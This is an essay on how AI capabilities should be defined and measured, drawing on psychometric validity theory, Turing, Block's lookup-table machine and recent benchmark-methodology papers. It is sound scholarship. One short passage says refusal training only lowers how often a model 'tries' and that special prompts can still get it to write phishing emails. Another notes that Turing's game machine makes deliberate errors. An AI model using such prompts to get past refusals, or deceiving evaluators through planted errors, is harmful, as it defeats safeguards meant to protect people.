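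People with the same ability may also work in different ways. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter might fail the same item, John because he can't remember a series of patterns and Peter because he can't picture a rotation. Borsboom cites simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person had a different internal structure, with one underlying factor for some and several for others. A model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people very well, although it was wrong about most individuals.

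For some attributes the two levels coincide. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man, so height has the same effect whether it varies within one person or between two. Borsboom calls such attributes locally homogeneous and thinks moods may be among them. An attribute is locally heterogeneous if its structure varies from person to person, as it would if distress had one dimension for some people and several for others. A stable trait, which doesn't vary within a person, is locally irrelevant. Borsboom finds it embarrassing that psychologists usually can't tell which of these they are studying.

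His definition of validity still holds because it requires only that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores, not that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's score.

### Weinberger's objection

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that the second claim implies the first. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, summarizes the argument and replies to it. Weinberger relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody intervened to set a variable to a given value. He held that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and ultimately in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in general intelligence cause differences in test scores would then have to accept that changing John's intelligence would change his scores.

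Borsboom replies that this would follow for a variable like smoking, but not for general intelligence. Whether John smokes doesn't depend on what other people do, so the only way to change the variable is to change John. But his position on a general intelligence factor is purely relative. If the factor is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, John's value of 1 means only that he is above 84% of the population. One could lower it to 0 by making John less intelligent, or by leaving him alone and raising everyone else until the mean reaches his original level. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, but he could have ridden just as fast and finished second if somebody else had been faster.

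Borsboom acknowledges that the reply works only if the test scores are relative too. A raw score isn't relative, because if John answers 40 items correctly, he still answers 40 after everyone else improves. Borsboom also says he doesn't find this reading of the models "desirable, plausible, or sensible". People who look for genes for intelligence, or for the neural basis of personality, assume there is something to find in the individual. So Borsboom has shown that Weinberger's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, but most researchers would not want the reading he offers instead.

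Other writers take slightly different positions. *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (2008) agrees that general intelligence makes sense only as a relation between individuals, but argues that models of it still constrain theories of how individual minds work. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, see a conflict between variables that come largely from comparing people and the common assumption that psychological kinds belong to persons.

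A general ability that researchers extract from a leaderboard of language models is relative in the same way. When stronger models join the leaderboard, an older model's position falls even if its answers stay the same. Its position may help explain why it ranks above another model, but not why it solved a particular problem. Saying that a model solved a problem because of its high reasoning ability makes a claim about what goes on inside the model, the kind of claim Weinberger thought unavoidable. Researchers can test such claims far more directly in models than in people, because they can copy a model, alter the copy and give it the same test.

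A total score may also have no single attribute behind it. Borsboom's example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from salary, education and neighborhood. He calls this an index, which people construct for their own purposes, and he doesn't think the question of validity applies to it. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) reaches a similar view of general intelligence from the mutualism model, in which abilities correlate because they strengthen one another as a person develops. If that model is right, general intelligence is an index with no causal role, and the choice between indices depends mainly on how well they predict. An AI model's average over many benchmarks may well be an index too, in which case the causal question applies to each benchmark but not to the average.

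### A real cause need not be a human one

The causal definition does not mention human processes, and Borsboom even applies it to cartoon characters. In his example, somebody measures how aggressive Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse are by counting aggressive acts in five randomly chosen minutes of film. This assumes that if Donald is more aggressive than Mickey across all their films, the difference will show up in the sample. Donald has no mind, and his aggression is a social construction, but Borsboom thinks neither fact matters to the logic of the measurement.

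The example suggests that the theory can accommodate outcome-defined constructs. If being able to add means getting sums right over a stated range, then systems that get more of the range right will tend to do better on a random sample from it. One can object that this isn't causation, since the sample is part of the range and a whole doesn't cause its parts. A stricter causal theorist would look for whatever inside the system produces the right answers. That is the carrying routine in the column adder and the stored sums in the table system. Either is a real cause of the score, whether or not it resembles anything in a human head.

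*From Prompts to Constructs* makes the stronger claim that a test psychologists wrote for people can't be valid for a language model that lacks the attribute being tested, however consistent its answers are. It cites the causal definition and warns of "mechanistic substitution", where a model produces its output by a different process from the one the intended interpretation assumes. For example, a model may agree that it feels anxious in social situations because such words often occur together in its training data. In people, anxiety depends on an experience of time, a persisting self and a body that threats can harm. Nobody has established that current language models have these, and if they don't, they have no anxiety for the test to measure.

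The best evidence in the paper comes from cases where researchers changed the test items. In tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most tasks but beat both humans and GPT-4 at recognizing faux pas. The right answer on the faux pas test was always that a character hadn't known something, and LLaMA2 was biased towards giving that answer. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, it failed to adjust. GPT-4 scored low because it avoided committing to an answer when asked whether a character knew, but it answered correctly when asked which was more likely. Neither model's original score reflected the ability that the test was meant to measure.

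The paper's general description of the substituted process is less convincing. It contrasts psychological processes with next-token prediction, the production of text one small unit at a time. But that describes the form of the output, not how the model computes each unit. A model that adds by carrying digits internally and one that looks up the whole sum would both be predicting the next token. Researchers need evidence about the particular case to show that a substitution has taken place, like the evidence from the faux pas experiment.

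A model's use of a different process also undermines only those interpretations that presuppose the human process. "This person is anxious" surely presupposes it, but "this system can do grade-school arithmetic" usually doesn't. *From Prompts to Constructs* asks for more evidence as claims become more ambitious. If a researcher uses a model to sort texts into categories, accuracy and reliability may be enough. If she uses it to learn how human minds work, she has to show that its internal processes are informative about theirs. The paper recommends "computational analogs" of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. An analog of conscientiousness might be a tendency to organize answers systematically and keep to the goal. A test of that tendency would need its own validation, but the model's lack of self-discipline wouldn't by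 itself make the test invalid.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks the causal theory is too demanding for research on language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares it with two rivals: Cronbach and Meehl's network account and Messick and Kane's inferential account.

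| Account | When a test is valid | Freiesleben's verdict for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The attribute exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Requires a belief in real attributes that is hard to defend |
| Inferential | Evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores | Avoids that belief but gives little help in working out what the construct is |
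| Nomological | Scores relate to other measures as a theory of the construct predicts | The best available, although researchers first have to build the network |

Freiesleben's main objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three replies. A causal theorist could point to research on models' internal mechanisms, which he finds too fragmentary so far. She could stop attributing capabilities to models, but people find such language useful for describing and predicting what models do, whether or not the capabilities are real attributes. Or she could identify a capability with the behavior itself. Freiesleben answers that one kind of behavior generally doesn't cause another, so without an inner cause she is left with statistical relations,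 much as in the network account.

He objects to the inferential account because it makes validity depend on so many things, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say where validity is established. He adds that Kane himself thinks inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

Freiesleben's own procedure starts with the network. For reasoning, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used hierarchy of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number series or judging a syllogism, and define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the results. They would then check whether that score relates to others as the theory predicts. For example,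 it should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

If the predictions fail, either the benchmarks or the network may be wrong. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit the human theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers have only begun to validate them carefully. He accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people. But changing the network changes what "reasoning" means, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of aggressiveness.

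### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can answer that Freiesleben attacks a stronger claim than the theory needs. Borsboom requires real differences between test-takers, and hardly anyone would deny that language models differ in something that makes some of them better at these tasks. However, this answer relies on the purely comparative reading that Borsboom himself finds unsatisfying, and it doesn't support the claim that a particular model reasons.

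Freiesleben also argues that psychologists' networks are too sparse to identify a construct partly because it is hard to test the same people on many things, whereas running more benchmarks on the same models is easy. More benchmarks would help rule out some rival explanations, but no number of additional tests within the table's range could distinguish the column adder from the table system. A richer network can therefore greatly improve claims about results, but it cannot settle a claim about process where two processes give the same results.

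Freiesleben answers Borsboom's warning about correlations by arguing that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. The example of the rods of equal length shows that this holds only where the test-takers vary.

Freiesleben's proposed reasoning score is also a weighted average of task scores, which makes it look more like Borsboom's index of socioeconomic status than a measurement. Freiesleben would say that its place in the network gives it a meaning that a mere sum lacks. That seems adequate for his stated purpose of describing, predicting and evaluating what models do, but not for claiming that models get their answers by reasoning, because that claim is about what produces the answers.

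### What interpretability research would have to show

To support a claim of that kind, researchers would have to look inside the models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a model produce which behavior. As of March 2026, Freiesleben judged that its results mainly concerned narrow matters, such as how models represent Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how they add. He wants robust links between internal structures and the behavior that people associate with complex capabilities such as reasoning.

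The two adding systems show what such a link could look like. If a researcher switches off the part of the column adder that handles carries, it should get 47 + 38 wrong and still get 23 + 45 right. If she deletes the entry for 47 + 38 from the table system, it should get only that sum wrong and still get 47 + 39 right. This experiment distinguishes two systems with identical scores by changing the supposed cause and watching the effect, as the causal theory requires.

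The equivalent for reasoning is much harder. Researchers would have to find something in the model that they could alter to change performance on series, syllogisms and planning problems alike, while leaving the recall of facts mostly intact. The effect should extend to kinds of problem they didn't use in the search, or they may have found only the machinery for one type of puzzle. Reasoning could depend on processes spread throughout the network rather than on a separate component, but those processes would be harder to alter without damaging everything else.

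Explaining one model's responses would still not explain why another model scores lower. Researchers would have to find the same mechanism in both and show that differences in it account for the gap. Borsboom points out that one can explain the rust on the Titanic by saying the ship was made of iron, because all iron rusts by the same reaction. Saying that a model solved a problem because it is good at reasoning would explain its success in this way only if models that are good at reasoning solve such problems by similar processes. If their processes are very different, people could still compare the models' results, but "reasoning ability" would not name a single cause of them.

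## Defining a capability by results

Under an outcome definition, comparing results is enough to judge whether a system has a capability. The best-known proposal of this kind is in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

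Turing wanted his imitation game to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, and language models are now such machines. He also considered the objection that a machine might fail the game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking is very different from what people do. He found this objection strong, but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could play the game well.

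The game rewards a machine for resembling a person rather than for being correct. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Someone testing only whether the machine can add would mark the answer wrong. Most outcome definitions of AI capabilities therefore judge by results, as Turing did, but don't require the machine to imitate a person.

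Turing's forecast is a more useful model for such definitions than the game itself. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. This is more definite than saying that machines will think, because it specifies the judge, the time, the storage and the success rate.

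### Why people care about results

An accountant who uses a model to fill in tax forms needs the figures to be right, no matter how the model got them. Her client pays the fine for wrong figures even if the model reasoned about every line. Regulators are often in the same position, because a convincing phishing email does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it understands deception.

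Results are also easier to agree on. Two accountants who may never agree about what reasoning is can still check the same 200 forms and count the errors. An outcome definition applies unchanged to a clerk, a model, and a clerk using a model, so an employer can compare them directly. With a process definition, the employer would first have to establish how each of them works. That may be impossible for a model that another company runs on its own servers, and it would have to be done again after every update.

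### Succeeding when the model tries

An outcome definition of a capability must require reliable success over many different items, because a single success can be luck. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) illustrate this with an imagined program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. How reliable a model must be depends on the purpose. An accountant may want nearly every form to be right, while a company worried about hate speech may be concerned if its model produces any.

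A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its abilities, just as an expert on Ming vases may misjudge one in poor light. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or changing how the software splits text into tokens (the small units a model processes), can improve results without any change to the model. Harding and Sharadin think most researchers therefore assume that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions.

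Counting a model as able to do a task whenever it reliably succeeds under some conditions is too generous, because the conditions can supply the answer. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right total without adding anything. A tester could write such a prompt for every sum. Harding and Sharadin rule this out with a conditional definition, on which a model is able to do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They say that a model producing such output "tries", but they don't mean that it has a will or intentions.

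One proposed test of trying uses only the model's outputs. The tester changes the numbers, and the answer should change. She then rewords the question without changing the numbers, and the answer should stay the same. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part, because it still outputs 57 when the sum becomes 24 + 34. A model instructed to name a random number between 50 and 60 may output 57 by chance, but it will probably fail the second part. The tester has to choose new numbers with a different sum, since 24 + 33 also makes 57. A model can pass both parts and still add badly, in which case it is trying but failing.

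Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums, attempts 800 and gets 760 right. It succeeds in 95% of its attempts, so on Harding and Sharadin's analysis it can probably add. But a shopkeeper who sent it those sums would get only 76% of the totals she needs. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. They are also wary of saying that a model has an ability if it tries only on a narrow range of items.

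The test doesn't require any particular process, even though it refers to "trying". The table system from the first section passes as long as its table contains the altered sums, because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording. Harding and Sharadin accept a similar result for people. They think it fair to say that somebody who has memorized every Ming vase in existence can detect forgeries. They also admit that no test of outputs can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behavior. A tester who cares about the difference can add a requirement about the model's internal states to the definition of success, which makes it a process definition.

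### Base models, fine-tuned models and tools

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text. Given the question "What is 23 + 34?", it may continue with more questions, as if the text came from a worksheet. Harding and Sharadin argue that this isn't evidence that the model can't add, because it hasn't tried to. If the tester puts several solved sums before the question, the model is likely to continue the pattern with an answer. Harding and Sharadin think such examples work partly by getting the model to try. Asking the model to write out its steps, by contrast, raises its chance of succeeding once it tries.

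Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's behavior. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, whose abilities need their own assessment. Companies often fine-tune models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training leaves most abilities intact and only makes the model try less often. It changes the model relatively little, a little more training can undo it, and users can get around it with special prompts. So a model that normally refuses to write phishing emails can still write them if some prompt reliably gets it to produce good ones.

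The analysis works less well when training is so effective that no prompt ever produces an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the analysis could also require the model to have some action practically open to it that would lead to success. An action is practically open to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

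When a model can use tools, evaluators have to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the trained network alone and treat prompts, filters and other surrounding software as conditions. If a filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its ability to produce them, although the product customers use lacks it. But if a calculator is also a condition, any model that can pass numbers to a calculator can multiply twelve-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin suggest a helpful rule: count a feature as part of the model if every evaluation holds it fixed. They also think very complex surrounding software creates a new model. In practice, it is probably clearest to make separate claims about the model alone and the model with a calculator, since both can be true claims about outcomes and a buyer needs to know which one she is paying for.

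### What a complete definition has to fix

"This model can do undergraduate physics" could mean that the model passes a multiple-choice test, solves most homework problems with a search engine, or could earn a degree. To make the statement a definite claim about outcomes, someone has to settle at least five things. The entries on the right are an invented example.

| Part | What it settles | One choice for undergraduate physics |
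|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Which problems count, and how much weight each kind gets | Written final-exam problems from the required courses of US physics degrees, with equal weight for each course and no laboratory work |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success on one problem | A physics lecturer gives at least 80% of the marks, using the exam's own marking scheme |
| Allowed resources | Tools, time, computing budget and number of attempts | A Python interpreter, no internet access, one attempt and ten minutes per problem |
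| Success rate | How often the system has to succeed | At least 85% of problems overall and at least 70% in every course |
| Conditions | Who asks, and how | A student pastes in the problem as printed and leaves all settings at their defaults |

The full claim would be that a named version of the model solves at least 85% of such exam problems, and at least 70% in each course, when a student pastes them in as printed. It would also specify that the model has a Python interpreter, no internet access, and one ten-minute attempt per problem. This wording is clumsy, but people can check it, and it includes what the short version left out. A model could meet this definition without being able to set up an experiment, and another could fail it only because it needs twelve minutes.

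Each part of the definition can change whether a model counts as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a programming task after an update, because the scoring rule did not handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. A minimum score for each course matters because a model could average 85% while failing most of quantum mechanics.

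Choosing the conditions is often the hardest part of the definition, especially when people compare models. Liang and colleagues, who created the HELM evaluations, gave every model the same prompts and regarded prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin object that a prompt may suit one model and handicap another, so a fair comparison should look for the conditions under which each model does best. HELM's approach seems better for predicting what an ordinary customer will get, and Harding and Sharadin's for finding out what an expert could get. A complete definition specifies which of these two uses it covers, so both results can be valid.

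### Block's stored-table machine

The most famous objection to defining mental abilities by results comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against a refined version of Turing's proposal, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He describes a machine that has this capacity but that he thinks is not intelligent.

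Block begins with every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large and clever team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations in the machine.

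The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for an hour, and its replies are always sensible because the programmers have prepared for everything the interrogator might type. Yet the machine only searches a list. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

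Block requires only that intelligent behavior not come from certain kinds of process, such as looking up whole conversations. The process doesn't have to be human. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked very differently. To show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already excludes some processes, he describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but once we know his method, we no longer credit him with the brilliance.

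### How far the replies go

Any stored table has a limit. Block's machine cannot respond after an hour, and a table of sums up to five digits fails at six. This is a good reply to the argument, based on Block's machine, that outcome definitions give credit for mere test performance, as long as the definition covers a wider range than the table. The reply fails when the range is small and closed, since a table can easily hold all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

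The same reply is weaker against Block's claim about intelligence. He points out that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. One can answer that a person who had unlimited memory and never died could go on forever, whereas the machine would still reach the end of its list. But Block replies that this answer separates a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motivation. It therefore describes how she works inside, so anyone who relies on it has already accepted his view that the process matters.

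Physics provides a different reply. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could manage. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If a store holds N bits, the longest conversation it can cover is

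t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube whose side is the tiny Planck length), would last about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times larger by Shieber's estimate, the store would last less than a second longer. Allowing for the time that signals take to cross the store reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimeter would last less than six seconds.

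In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replies to John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Levesque replaces the Chinese with sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. Listing every answer would take roughly 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many for any real book, so the book would have to contain a procedure for working out the answers, and a man who followed it would be adding.

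These calculations are strong evidence that a real system in a long conversation isn't just a stored table. They don't refute Block's main argument, because he needs only a logically possible machine. If intelligence means the capacity to respond sensibly, then even a physically impossible machine with that capacity would count as intelligent. The calculations also don't rule out every unintelligent system. Block suggests combining a smaller table with conversational tricks, like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Shieber's limit applies to machines that store whole conversations, so it doesn't settle how far a language model relies on memorized fragments and rules of thumb.

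An outcome theorist can also include the physical limit in the definition. Turing's forecast already does so, because a computer with 10⁹ binary digits of storage couldn't hold anything like Block's list. Block considers a similar proposal, that intelligence must avoid an exponential growth in search, and answers that any condition on internal processing concedes his point. That seems right for a rule about how a system searches, but a limit on total storage is more like a ban on notes in a physics exam. The ban restricts what a student may bring in but not how she thinks, and she can memorize every formula in the textbook without breaking it.

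The last reply is to accept Block's verdict that the machine isn't intelligent, but maintain that it can hold a sensible conversation for an hour, which is all that an outcome-defined conversational ability means. This answers Block's argument even in its purely logical form, because the argument shows only that intelligence is not an outcome-defined construct. Someone who holds that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly can't give this reply. Block's argument is less of a problem for Turing, who proposed to replace the question about thinking, not to define the word. Anyone who accepts Block's verdict, however, can't cite a high score as proof that a model thinks or reasons, if those words exclude looking up the answers.

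### Why memorized test answers still matter

Memorized test answers can make a score misleading even for someone who cares only about results. A benchmark is a sample from the range of tasks in the definition, and its score is a good estimate of the success rate over the whole range if the sample represents that range. Freiesleben lists the usual statistical conditions, including that the test items be independent of the test-taker. Items that were in a model's training data are not independent of the model, because it was trained on those specific problems.

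Suppose a physics benchmark contains 200 problems from a range of 50,000. A model has seen 80 of the 200 with their solutions and reproduces them all. It solves 60% of the other 120, which makes 72, so its score is 152 out of 200, or 76%. If it has memorized hardly any of the remaining 49,800 problems, its success rate over the range is only about 60%. In general, if a model has memorized a share m of the test and solves a share p of fresh problems,

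score = m + (1 − m) × p

With m = 0.4 and p = 0.6, this gives 0.76. The outcome theorist objects that 76% is wrong, without having to claim that memorized answers are worthless. If the model had memorized 40% of all 50,000 problems, the sample would be representative and 76% would be right.

So the same memorization can invalidate one claim about a model without affecting another. Harding and Sharadin point out that an expert who has only memorized the vases he was shown could still work for an auctioneer who sells only those vases. Similarly, some customer-service systems let people choose only from a fixed menu of questions. If the test contains the same questions as the menu, a model that has memorized every answer will do as well with customers as it did on the test. But its score would be very weak evidence of how it would do if the company let customers type their own questions.

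Harding and Sharadin cite a study of causal reasoning by Kıcıman and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs. A tester can check for memorization by giving a model part of an item and seeing whether it supplies the rest. She can also reword the items, although Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it is unclear how much rewording is enough. New problems written after the model's training ended largely avoid that doubt, but they give a good estimate only if they cover the same range and have the same mix of difficulty.

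## Measuring abilities instead of tasks

An outcome definition covers only the tasks it names. If a model solves 85% of undergraduate physics exam problems, someone who wants to know about engineering problems has to write a new definition and run a new test. People rarely assess each other one task at a time. An employer who learns that an applicant reasons well expects her to cope with tasks that neither of them has thought of yet. Some AI researchers want capability claims to work the same way. They see a capability as an ability that explains why a system succeeds on some tasks and fails on others, rather than as a set of results or a particular way of producing them. Knowing the ability should help people predict how the system will do on untested tasks.

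### Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

*Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does the tasks its developers built it for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which characterizes the system by its cognitive abilities. Task-oriented methods include testing the system on a benchmark, matching it against other systems, and having judges compare it with a person, as in Turing's game.

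In *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation* (2014), lecture slides for the Spanish AI association AEPIA, Hernández-Orallo argues that machines can do things that require intelligence in people without being intelligent themselves. This is his objection to Marvin Minsky's popular definition of AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Someone who plays chess well probably has a good memory and plans ahead, which helps her elsewhere, but a chess program may only be able to play chess. A result that is good evidence of a general ability in a person can therefore be no evidence of one in a machine. This hardly matters for a program that will only ever play chess, so task-oriented evaluation suits specialized systems. It works less well for a general assistant, because nobody can list everything its users will ask.

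In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Hernández-Orallo argues that the ability tests psychologists wrote for people can't be used directly to measure AI, although parts of them can be adapted. He lists 14 abilities and proposes relating both human tests and AI benchmarks to them.

### What a task demands

We can infer little about ability from a result unless we know how difficult the task is and what it takes to do it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam. We can't predict from that average which of two AIME problems the model will solve, even if one is very easy and the other very hard. The average would also fall if the problems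 were harder, even though the model would be the same.

An item can become more difficult without demanding more of any ability. Suppose a model gets simple additions right 95% of the time. If an item contains ten of them and counts as correct only when all ten are, the model will succeed on about 60% of such items (0.95¹⁰). The lower score comes from the item's length, though a tester might mistake it for weak arithmetic. Multiple-choice formats make items easier, because a model can guess the right answer without having the ability being tested. And when a model fails a word problem, it may have misread the story, lacked a fact about the world or miscalculated. The tester has to describe the items before she can infer much about the model.

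### Ability as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought evaluators should also ask how a system came by its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy any level of skill at a task, either by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

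efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of the solution the system had before training, and experience measures how much relevant information it received during training. Generalization difficulty measures how much of the solution to the test can't be derived from the best solution to the training examples. Chollet then averages over many tasks. He defines all these quantities by the length of the shortest program that produces the required result. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

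The formula separates systems that have the same addition score. The table system from the first section had seen every test sum beforehand, so its generalization difficulty and its efficiency are both zero. The column adder was given the whole method by its builder, so its priors are as large as possible. A child who learns to carry from twenty worked sums, and can then add numbers of any length, does much better than either. The definition concerns how a system acquired its skill, not which operations it uses to answer. A system that quickly learned the column method and one that quickly invented some stranger method could be equally intelligent.

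Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He tried to hold priors constant by requiring only basic knowledge that people share, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He gave each puzzle a different rule to limit the value of practice. Developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and few people know how much relevant material a language model has already seen, so the score alone doesn't give the model's efficiency.

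Most users don't need to know how efficiently a model learns. An accountant loses nothing if her model needed a million examples to learn to fill in tax forms. Efficiency matters to her only when the tax rules change and there are few examples of the new forms.

### From demand ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure what a model can do now, however it learned to do it. They first rate each test item on 18 demands, using rubrics with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above and three sample items per level. Eleven demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modeling (working out what others think and want). Five are areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. They also rate how hard it is to guess the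 answer.

They collected 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each question on every demand, producing 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five of the authors rated 50 questions per demand, with three people on each question, and discussed any large differences. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics as their authors intended, but it doesn't show that the levels match how difficult the questions are for other models.

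Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a curve for each model and demand, showing how success falls as the level of the demand rises. Most questions make several demands, so each curve uses only questions where no other demand is rated higher than the one being studied. A model's ability is the level at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on the 3,785 questions that remained. It should therefore get about half of the questions at that level right.

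Unlike an average score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of these science questions right. If a tester included the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. The ability also doesn't change when someone tests other models, unlike a position on a leaderboard. Abilities above 5 are much less certain, because the ratings stop there. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that every model fails, and give it half the total weight.

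The 18 abilities make up a model's ability profile, which a tester can compare with the demands of a new question. One of the paper's examples has four premises: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The question is what follows about A and E, and the answer is nothing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modeling. The other numbers in the table are invented.

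| Demand | Level of the question | Model A's ability | Model B's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Mind modeling | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The wording is easy for both models, and B's weakness in mind modeling doesn't matter here. A's logical reasoning is one level below what the question requires. The item response formula from the second section, with a discrimination of 1.5, gives A an 18% chance of success and B an 82% chance. A's chance would rise to 82% on a question that rates only 2 for logical reasoning.

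### How well the ratings predict success

In their main tests of prediction, Zhou and colleagues train a separate classifier for each model to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether that model will answer correctly. They don't compare the model's ability profile with the question's demands, so the results are evidence about the ratings and only indirectly about the profiles.

The table compares this classifier with two others that use the text of the question. One is a fine-tuned language model, and the other uses an average of numerical codes for the words. Each score is how often the classifier gives a higher chance of success to a question the tested model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

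| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

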